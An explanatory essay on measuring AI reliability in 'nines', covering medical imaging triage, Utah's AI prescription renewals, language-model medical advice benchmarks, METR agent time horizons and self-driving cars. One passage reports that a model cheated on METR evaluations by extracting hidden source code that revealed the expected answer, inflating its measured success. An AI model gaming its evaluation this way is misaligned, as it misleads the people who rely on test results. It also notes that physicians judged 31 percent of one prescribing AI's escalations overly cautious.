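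Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, tested a different product, Annalise CXR Enterprise, in a silent trial, in which the software runs on real patients' images without affecting their care. Over a year at five British hospital sites, it analysed 63,083 X-rays and called 12,422 of them normal. Experts found 31 clinically significant misses. The reported miss rate of 0.05 percent, or about one in 2,000 (3.3 nines), is a share of all the X-rays, but radiologists would still read the 50,661 that the software called abnormal. Among those it called normal, the miss rate was one in 400, or 2.6 nines.

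The experts also had to discard 412 cases because another program had mislabelled the radiologists' written reports. These labelling errors outnumbered the significant misses 13 to one. At two or three nines of reliability, a failure rate means little until someone has checked the labels.

Developers can reduce misses by making the software more cautious, but it then clears fewer images. In another Danish study, of 1,961 patients, lead researcher Louis Plesner estimated that AI could report more than half of all normal chest X-rays, with fewer clinically relevant errors than the current standard. That is about twice the share ChestLink cleared. Plesner told the Radiological Society of North America that hospitals should test one of the study's thresholds on new patients before using the method widely.

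### Good averages that hide dangerous misses

A program can do well on average and still fail badly on a small group of patients, a problem called hidden stratification. Suppose it finds all 980 common tumours in a test set but only 10 of the 20 that belong to a rare, aggressive type. Its sensitivity is 99 percent overall but 50 percent for the tumours most likely to kill. If the test set labels them all simply as "cancer", evaluators will see only the overall figure.

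*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20 percent on clinically important groups. One experiment tested a program for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The program scored 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The score is the chance that the program ranks a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above a random one without. The program had apparently learned to recognise the treatment, and it did worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

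The paper describes how researchers can look for such gaps by labelling the subtypes in more detail, examining the program's errors for patterns, or using an algorithm to group similar images. Storey and colleagues examined the errors in their trial and found that most missed findings were subtle or overlapping lesions. A low overall miss rate would therefore be less reassuring for a patient with an early, faint tumour.

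Medicine has a heavy tail of rare diseases and unusual presentations, and few of them appear often enough, even in a large trial, for researchers to measure the failure rate. MASAI had about 420 cancers in its AI group, so a type that makes up 2 percent of cancers would have appeared about eight times. Even if screening had caught all eight, the true miss rate for that type could still be as high as about 30 percent.

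Researchers often do not know which groups to check. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that important failures do not always match the patient details that developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that grouping images by a network's internal numbers may not reveal errors caused by differences that training taught the network to ignore as irrelevant, such as how a machine took the images.

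### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law do not technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The software is allowed to renew 191 common drugs for up to 90 days. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

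The software asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a physician to check the first 250 patients' prescriptions before they go to a pharmacy. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases, in which physicians check every renewal beforehand, then every renewal soon afterwards, and finally only a random sample.

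The Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI of a second company, Legion, to agree with physicians on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests to renew psychiatric drugs, then on more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. The software must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

These tests are too small to show that serious harm is rare. Legion could pass with four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. Nine in 1,000 is consistent with a true disagreement rate as high as 1.6 percent. Most disagreements are probably harmless, but a fault that seriously hurt one patient in 10,000 would have only a 12 percent chance of appearing in 1,250 requests.

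Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results for Doctronic's first five months that were well below Legion's thresholds. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97 percent of cases. The AI escalated the other 28 percent of requests to a physician, and physicians considered 31 percent of those escalations overly cautious.

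The 97 percent figure is lenient because it counts approval from either physician as success, but the 91 percent figure may be too strict. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If two physicians agree on only about nine renewals in ten, agreement with a single physician can't measure a second nine of reliability (99 percent). An AI could reach 99 percent agreement if it handled only requests that no physician would dispute, which may be realistic for Legion's narrow list of drugs, or if the reviewers stopped checking carefully.

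About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The reported disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk, though outside testers found vulnerabilities that someone could deliberately exploit. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial. The state refused because physicians were still checking every renewal. Doctronic was still in phase one after seven months, so its safety record reflects the combined performance of the AI and its physicians. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the programme also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI.

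### How often language models give dangerous advice

Many doctors and patients ask language models medical questions that are more open-ended than a prescription renewal. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 models on 100 cases based on real requests from primary-care doctors for a specialist's advice. Physicians, mostly specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions by how much harm a doctor would do by wrongly taking or omitting each one. The researchers compared the models' advice with these ratings. A 2026 version added ten variants of each case, for 1,100 tasks in total.

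| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with potential for severe harm, best system | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| Cases with potential for severe harm, worst system | 22.2% | 24.6% |
| Cases with potential for severe harm, doing nothing | 29% | 37% |
| Omissions as a share of severe errors | 76.6% | over 80% |

The best score rose from about 1.1 to 1.5 nines per case. The two versions tested different systems and scored them differently, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But doing nothing scored worse under the new method, so more lenient scoring is unlikely to explain the gain.

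These percentages are not rates of actual injury. They assume that a doctor follows the advice as if it were complete, and the cases were difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist. Wu and colleagues also say that their automated grader was strict, often counting an action as missing when the model had only implied it.

Clinicians make such errors too. In the 2025 version, ten internal-medicine physicians answered 30 of the cases without AI. On a safety score that gives more weight to severe errors, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. A model whose answers could cause severe harm in several percent of difficult cases may therefore still be safer than a generalist working alone.

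*IatroBench* (2026) also found that omissions were the larger problem, with higher average harm scores for omissions than for bad recommendations in all six models it tested. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for bad recommendations. The ranking of the models deserves some caution, because one of Anthropic's Opus models did the grading and Opus also had the lowest omission score of the six.

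Having a clinician check the answer, the usual safeguard, works less well for omissions. A physician may notice a dangerous drug in a treatment plan, but nothing on the page shows that a blood test is missing. A second AI model can help. In the 2026 version of their study, Wu and colleagues found that having a different model review the advice worked better than having a model review its own, but the gains depended on a strong model doing the final review.

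The researchers also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians answered six cases each, with different levels of access to AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their treatment plans, but many barely used it, and those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. They often left out appropriate actions the AI had suggested. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the AI did alone.

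## Repeated trials of AI agents at higher success rates

A physician can read a language model's advice before it affects a patient, but an AI agent carries out the work itself. An agent is a language model that takes many actions in a row, such as searching files, writing code and running it, until it determines that the task is finished. An early mistake can ruin all the later work, so each action needs more nines of reliability than the user needs for the whole task.

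### How errors compound

An agent that gets each step right with probability p completes an n-step task with probability p^n, if the steps are independent and it never repairs a mistake. A car's success rate per mile compounds over a trip in the same way.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 7 |
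| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Each extra nine per step lets the agent work about ten times as long before its chance of success falls to a half.

Real agents do better than this if they catch their mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 1 percent of steps wrong, a check catches nine in ten of those mistakes, and the agent redoes the step until the check passes. About 0.1 percent of steps then stay wrong, and the chance of getting 100 steps in a row right rises from 37 to 90 percent. Programmers already have checks like this in the tests they can run after every change to a program.

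A check is less useful if it misses the same mistakes the agent does, just as separately written programs often shared the same faults. The agent must also be able to undo the step, which is possible when it writes a faulty function but not when it sends an email.

The formula also fails when mistakes cluster, this time by underestimating the agent's success rate. An agent that averages one mistake per 100-step task finishes 37 percent of tasks without a mistake if the mistakes are independent. If they come in bursts of ten, because one false assumption causes mistakes in the next ten steps, the agent finishes about 90 percent of tasks without a mistake.

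### Time horizons

Two agents may take very different numbers of steps to do the same task, so steps are a poor unit for comparing them. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, instead measures each task by how long it takes a person. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean the agent works for two hours.

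METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals attempt them against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each agent then tries each task several times, usually six or eight, and METR fits this curve to the results:

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives a horizon of h(1/p − 1)^(1/β) at any success rate p. The 80 percent horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50 percent horizon if β is 1, and an eighth if β is 2/3.

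Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figures from a report METR published in May 2026, which covered models from February and March.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Best public models | about 12 hours (range 5 to 61) | about 1.5 hours (range 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes) |
| AI companies' internal models | probably 16 hours or more | probably 3 to 4 hours |

METR has since added longer tasks and published the results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working week is presumably a 50 percent horizon. Metavert puts the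 80 percent horizons of earlier models at a quarter to a tenth of their 50 percent horizons. If that ratio still holds, a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours implies an 80 percent horizon of 4 to 10 hours.

These figures are rough, partly because few people have done the longest tasks. According to METR's January 2026 release post, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the 1.1 suite had measured human times, and Faisal reports that the times in the new suite are mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible systematic errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. The growth rate is therefore more trustworthy than the horizon on any given date.

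Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR's January 2026 note on the measure's limits puts them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where an agent must operate a computer by looking at the screen.

### Why the tests stop short of 99 percent

METR reports time horizons at 50 and 80 percent success, which are 0.3 and 0.7 on the scale of nines, so both are below the first nine. It does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

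By the rule of three, an agent would have to complete about 300 different tasks of similar length without a failure to demonstrate 99 percent success at that length. METR's roughly 230 tasks range in length from one second to more than 20 hours. Running each task eight times does not make up for having too few tasks at each length, because an agent that has solved a task once is likely to solve it again.

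Failures on easy tasks can distort estimates of a model's time horizon. In a March 2026 analysis of its own method, METR took the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although this improved the model's record, it lowered its 50 percent horizon from 12 hours to 9, while almost doubling its 80 percent horizon to over 2 hours. The standard curve predicts nearly certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve slope more gently, which raises its predictions for long tasks.

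METR also tried a version of the curve that never rises above 99.5 percent. Some research on human reliability suggests that people fail at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks, and METR applied the same idea to language models. This curve has no 99.9 percent horizon, because it predicts a lower success rate than that on even the shortest tasks. In METR's test, it predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about as well as the standard curve did.

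Shorter tasks may not be much easier. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Splitting a 30-minute job into ten 3-minute pieces may therefore add little reliability on each piece, and the agent then has to get all ten right.

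### Ord's constant-hazard model

A mathematical model could fill the gap if it described why agents fail. Ord (2025) proposed a very simple one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing, called the hazard, during each minute that the task would take a person. The success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by h, the 50 percent horizon, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life. The success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h).

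Setting this equal to p and taking logarithms gives t/h = ln p/ln 0.5. For 99 percent success, ln 0.99 is −0.01005 and ln 0.5 is −0.693, so the 99 percent horizon is 0.0145 of the 50 percent one, or about 1/70. For 99.9 percent, the ratio is about 1/700, and each further nine shortens the horizon about tenfold. Before rounding, the 70 and 700 are 69 and 693, the same numbers as in the table of compounding errors, because the model is the p^n formula with minutes in place of steps.

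Newer results do not fit the constant-hazard model well. It predicts that an agent's 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times its 50 percent horizon. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, that is 3.9 hours, but METR's estimate was about 1.5 hours. Ord no longer defends the constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data.

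A Weibull curve gives the success rate on a task of length t as e^(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the scale and k determines whether the hazard stays constant during the task (k = 1) or falls (k < 1). Hamilton found k significantly below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the 99 percent horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50 percent horizon, compared with 1/70 under a constant hazard, and the 99.9 percent horizon is about 1/54,000 of it.

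The next table extends three curves to higher success rates. All three have a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours. The logistic curve (METR's) and the Weibull curve also pass through METR's 80 percent estimate of 1.5 hours, which requires a β of 2/3 for the logistic and a k of 0.545 for the Weibull.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
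| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 27 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 44 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 1.4 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

The two better-fitting curves agree closely at 90 percent but differ fivefold at 99.9 percent. Horizons at 99.9 percent make little sense in any case, since hardly any useful task takes a person 0.3 seconds. The disagreement is larger when each curve is free to fit all the data. Ord notes that the Weibull's 99 percent horizon is then a twentieth of the logistic's, that the logistic fits slightly better overall, and that horizons at 99 percent are "deeply uncertain". *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a Bayesian reanalysis of the same results, argues that even the 80 percent horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

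A falling hazard can arise because some tasks suit an agent and others don't, even if the agent doesn't settle into a task and become more careful. The unsuitable tasks would produce most of the failures at short lengths, and the suitable ones most of the successes at long lengths. METR's data on GPT-5 are evidence for this explanation. The model had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

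### Succeeding every time

An average success rate of 50 percent could mean that an agent succeeds half the time on every task, or that it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. Only repeated runs of each task can distinguish the two cases. In 2024, Yao and colleagues introduced tau-bench, a test in which agents act as customer-service staff for a shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow the company's written rules. They also introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task k times in a row, averaged over all tasks.

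GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, succeeded at about 61 percent of the shop tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was below 25 percent. If every task had the same 61 percent chance of success, pass^8 would have been only about 2 percent. Much of GPT-4o's unreliability therefore came from particular tasks that it tended to get wrong.

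GPT-5's results on METR's tasks make the arithmetic clearer. Suppose its chance of success was exactly one half on the middle third.

| | GPT-5's pattern | A coin flip on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on one attempt | 50% | 50% |
| Succeeds eight times out of eight | 33% | 0.4% |
| Succeeds at least once in eight | 66% | 99.6% |

With a perfect check on the answers, retrying would solve nearly all the tasks in the right-hand column, but only about a third of the tasks GPT-5 fails, because it fails the other two thirds every time.

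Even eight successes in a row are weak evidence that an agent is reliable at a task, since an agent that fails 31 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of achieving them. Thousands more runs would strengthen the evidence for that task but would not show how reliably the agent performs a slightly different one.

Rabanser and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study led from Princeton, took its definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It divides reliability into four parts and measures them with twelve metrics:

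- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how well it copes with changed conditions, such as a reworded request or a tool that stops working.
- Predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is how much harm its failures do.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on tau-bench and on GAIA, a set of questions that require an assistant to search and use tools. Newer models were considerably more accurate but only slightly more reliable. They conclude that developers have to test for reliability separately, because more capable models are not automatically more reliable.

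That result dates from February 2026, and several generations of models have appeared since. Consistency also differs from a low failure rate, because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. A model that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds half the time has become more capable but less consistent. Some of the slow progress may therefore come from models reaching harder tasks, where their results are still mixed. But this can't explain poor robustness or overconfidence, which are the weaknesses that matter most when nobody is watching the agent.

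*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a broader survey, adds that agents that act on the outside world also need tests of how well they recover from mistakes. It describes the harm from agents' failures as heavy-tailed, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic. Two agents with the same pass^8 could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

### When the answer key is wrong

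A test can't measure a failure rate much lower than the error rate of its own answer key. If a share e of the answers in the key is wrong, and a system gives the right answer with probability s, the system scores about s(1 − e), assuming its right answers never match the wrong key. The table shows what happens when 2 percent of the key is wrong.

| True success rate | True nines | Score on the test |
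|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 88.2% |
| 99% | 2 | 97.0% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 97.9% |
| 100% | unlimited | 98.0% |

The third nine, from 99% to 99.9%, raises the score by 0.9 percentage points, about the margin of error on a test of 1,000 questions. All further improvement can add at most another 0.1 points.

In 2025, Vendrow and colleagues at MIT released "platinum" versions of fifteen popular test sets, in which they had corrected wrong answers and removed ambiguous questions. The best models at the time still failed some of the remaining questions, including arithmetic problems written for schoolchildren. The cleaning also exposed differences between models that flaws in the original sets had hidden. On the original 1,319 questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 405B each made 45 apparent errors, or about 1.5 nines. On the 1,209 questions in the platinum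 version, Claude made 2 errors (about 2.8 nines) and Llama made 17 (about 1.9 nines).

Both of those models are now old, and a late-2026 model may well answer all 1,209 questions correctly. By the rule of three, a perfect score would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 400. Failures on easy work persisted into early 2026, when METR saw them in its shortest tasks while testing Opus 4.6.

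Scoring can also err in the agent's favour. In June 2026, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. Metavert reports that, on METR tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs that the automatic scoring had passed. An apparent success rate of 80 percent would then be 67 percent at most. At a success rate of 99.9 percent, one undetected cheat in a thousand runs would be as common as genuine failures.

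### Whether later nines keep pace

All three curves in the horizon table imply that each additional nine takes the same amount of time, as long as horizons keep doubling at a steady rate and the curve keeps its shape. On tasks much shorter than the horizon, the logistic failure rate is close to (t/h)^β. With β at 2/3, cutting it tenfold takes about five doublings of h, or 18 months at 3.6 months each. The constant-hazard model gives 12 months per nine, and the Weibull model gives 22. Karpathy's recollection of Tesla implies 20 to 30 months.

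But the steady pace comes from the curves, not from counts of rare failures. METR has observed that its 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend. That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it, from 50 to 80 percent, covers only four tenths of a nine. The version of the curve with a 99.5 percent ceiling fits about as well, and under it progress stops at 2.3 nines.

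Figures from real work are less encouraging. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by how long the tasks would take a person. The last two rows of this table come from fitting a logistic curve to the two success rates for each month, with each band of task lengths placed at its geometric midpoint.

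| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2- to 4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4- to 8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

On this reading, agents became much better at finishing long tasks but only slightly more dependable on short ones. The calculation is fragile because it extends a line through two points to success rates well above both. Naam (2026), an investor and writer, reaches a similar conclusion from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Faisal gives Naam's estimates as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The corresponding extrapolations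 are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours.

Shorter horizons are expected in real work because the tasks are messier than METR's, which come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The slow growth of the 80 percent horizon is harder to explain. Staff may have given the agents harder work as they improved, and some assignments may be impossible for anyone to finish unaided, which would limit the success rate however good the agents became. If neither effect is large, agents are already progressing from 50 to 80 percent more slowly in real work than in METR's tests, before reaching 90 percent, the first nine, on tasks of an hour or more.

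## How the required reliability changes the time AI seems to take

Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but their failure rate fell only from 77 to 54 percent, which is less than a sixth of a nine. A researcher who could discard the bad results got twice as many good ones, while anyone who needed three nines saw almost no change.

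### One rate of progress, three waiting times

Suppose a field cuts its failure rate tenfold every T years, adding one nine of reliability each time. If a system fails with probability p₀ at its first demonstration, its failure probability after t years is p₀ × 10^(−t/T). It reaches a required failure rate p* after T × log₁₀(p₀/p*) years. The logarithm is the number of nines missing at the first demonstration, so the wait from demonstration to use is T years for each missing nine.

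The table follows one system that works 90 percent of the time when its makers first show it. T is three years.

| Year | Success rate | Gain since the row above | Failures per million uses | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | | 100,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 99% | 9 points | 10,000 | 2 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 0.9 points | 1,000 | 3 |
| 9 | 99.99% | 0.09 points | 100 | 4 |
| 12 | 99.999% | 0.009 points | 10 | 5 |
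| 15 | 99.9999% | 0.0009 points | 1 | 6 |

A customer who needs 90 percent reliability can start on the day of the demonstration and will think progress is fast. One who needs 99 percent waits three years, and one who needs 99.9999 percent waits 15. After nine years of steady progress, the field looks stalled to that last customer because the system still fails 100 times as often as they can accept.

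The usual chart of test scores makes steady progress look like a stall. On a chart 100 millimetres tall, running from 0 to 100 percent, the line rises 9 millimetres in the first three years and 0.9 in the next three. All the progress after year six adds up to 0.1 millimetres, which is less than the thickness of the line. If the vertical axis shows the logarithm of the failure rate instead, the line moves by the same amount every three years.

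The wait also depends on where the human range lies on the scale. On an exam where people score from 50 to 95 percent, the worst candidates make ten times as many errors as the best, so the human range is one nine wide. A system that scores 90 percent is already inside it. Drivers may also differ by a factor of ten, but their range is at a much higher level of reliability. Waymo's human baseline of about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles is equivalent to 4.4 nines per ten-mile ride. A car that had an injury crash on one ride in ten would need another 3.4 nines, or about ten years at this pace, to match the average driver. AI would take three years to cross either range, but in driving it would first spend a decade below the range, where it would seem useless.

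Errors in T, the time it takes to gain one nine, matter more when more nines are missing. If T could be anything from two to eight years, a task that needs one more nine is two to eight years away, while a task that needs five more is 10 to 40 years away.

### Four decades of driving milestones

| Year | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 1986 | A truck from Carnegie Mellon University drives itself on roads |
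| 1995 | The university's Navlab 5 steers itself for about 98 percent of a 2,800-mile trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while people work the pedals |
| 2015 | A Google car takes a blind man, Steve Mahan, through Austin with nobody else inside |
| 2020 | Waymo opens a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area |
| 2026 | Waymo runs about 4,000 driverless cars in 15 American cities |

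Karpathy told Patel he would not say that self-driving took a decade, because he counts from the 1986 truck. He also thinks it isn't finished, since by "self-driving" he means a world in which people no longer need a driving licence. By that measure it has taken 40 years so far, compared with the five years between Mahan's ride and the first public service.

At Karpathy's pace of 20 to 30 months per nine, the 34 years from the truck to the Phoenix service would have produced 14 to 20 nines, far more than any driver has. His pace can't have held throughout, and for much of that time only small research groups were working on the problem. It fits the later years better. His faultless Waymo ride was in about 2014, and the six years from then to the public service would have added 2.4 to 3.6 nines, a range that includes the 3.4 needed for the ten-mile ride in the example. This is only a rough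 match, though, because nobody has published how often the 2014 car failed.

*Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo more than tripled its rides in 2025, to 15 million. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives a figure of 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026.

Waymo still accounts for only about one in every 19,000 miles of American driving. It drove about 175 million rider-only miles in the year to June 2026, while Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

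### How long a nine has taken

Estimating T requires counting the same kind of failure in the same way at two dates. Very few records allow this. The table gives the best available records for driving, with human drivers for comparison.

| What someone counted | Period | Nines gained | Time per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's recollection of Tesla | about 5 years | 2 or 3 | 20 to 30 months |
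| Takeovers in Waymo's California test cars | 2015 to 2020 | 1.4 | 3.6 years |
| The same takeovers, a year later | 2015 to 2021 | 0.8 | 7.4 years |
| Waymo's airbag crashes | about a year, to June 2026 | 0.13 | about 8 years |
| Deaths per mile on American roads | 2015 to 2025 | 0.02 | about 500 years |

The takeover figures come from reports that California requires from companies testing with a safety driver. Waymo's cars went about 1,200 miles per takeover in 2015 and 30,000 in 2020, but only 8,000 in 2021. Including the 2021 figure doubles the estimate of T. Each company decides which takeovers to count, and the routes changed between reports, so a worse figure may only mean that the cars drove on harder streets.

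Airbag crashes are a better measure because they leave little room for judgement, but there have been so few that the 95 percent interval runs from a gain of a third of a nine to a slight loss. T could be three years, or the cars may not have improved on this measure at all.

Even the crash counts are uncertain. An undated example on Waymo's safety page gives 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, while Understanding AI's figures imply the same number in 96 million. Both could be right only if the cars drove 25 million miles without an airbag crash, and the chance of that is about one in 6,000 at the lower of the two rates. More likely, Waymo changed its counting method or the underlying data. Starting from the 71.1 million figure would more than double the gain in nines.

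Tesla and Zoox have not published the driverless mileage needed for a similar estimate. In medicine, the two versions of the NOHARM study of AI advice differ too much to provide an estimate. The estimate of 12 to 22 months for each additional nine in agents' reliability came from extending fitted curves, not from counting rare failures.

The last row of the table also shows how slowly human drivers improve. The target for a machine hardly changes while engineers work towards it, unless they choose a different group of drivers to compare it with.

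### Which driver to beat

The table converts several possible standards into nines beyond the average driver. RAND has studied the 10, 75 and 90 percent reductions. The hundredfold reduction comes from a 2018 study by Peng Liu and colleagues, cited in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). The study found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers but would broadly accept only cars a hundred times as safe. The figure for a sober, attentive driver is an assumption.

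| Required crash rate | Extra nines | Extra wait if T is 2 years | Extra wait if T is 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% below average | 0.05 | 1 month | 4 months |
| Half the average (assumed for sober, attentive drivers) | 0.3 | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 75% below average | 0.6 | 1.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% below average | 1 | 2 years | 8 years |
| A hundredth of the average | 2 | 4 years | 16 years |

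Waymo has 82 percent fewer injury crashes than its human baseline, which makes it about 5.6 times as safe as the average driver on that measure. It has already passed the first three standards. It needs another quarter of a nine to reach the fourth and 1.25 nines to reach the last. Reaching the last would take two and a half years at the faster pace and ten at the slower.

The hundredfold standard may be out of reach however good the software becomes. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, in which other drivers often hit the Waymo from behind. Even if the company eliminated every other kind of crash, its cars would be only about 12 times as safe as the baseline. A hundredfold standard makes more sense for crashes that the car could have avoided.

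Nobody knows exactly how safe a sober, attentive driver is per mile. Waymo compares its software in simulations with a "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict" driver, but says it can't calculate a real-world crash rate for such a driver because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, considers this model too simple because it covers only what a driver does once a danger is visible, whereas a good driver would already have slowed down near a crowd. Koopman prefers the standard of a competent commercial driver.

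Better cars also make their drivers seem safer. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that found its cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90 percent fewer than recent human-driven models. Those figures imply that people driving the newer cars had about a fifth fewer claims than human drivers overall, an improvement of about a tenth of a nine.

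Koopman and Widen describe how a comparison with the average driver could make a bad computer driver look safe. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 10 percent fewer deaths than average, but all of the improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The fleet beats the average driver, but a person driving the same car might be safer than the computer.

Death rates differ more between types of road than between average drivers and the 75 percent standard. Koopman and Widen note that Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as its safest, a difference of 0.7 of a nine.

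### RAND's case for starting early

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) against waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars. As RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* explains, they compared 500 scenarios for how the cars might arrive, spread and improve. For each, they estimated how many people would die if the cars came into wide use when they were 10 percent safer than human drivers, rather than 75 or 90 percent safer.

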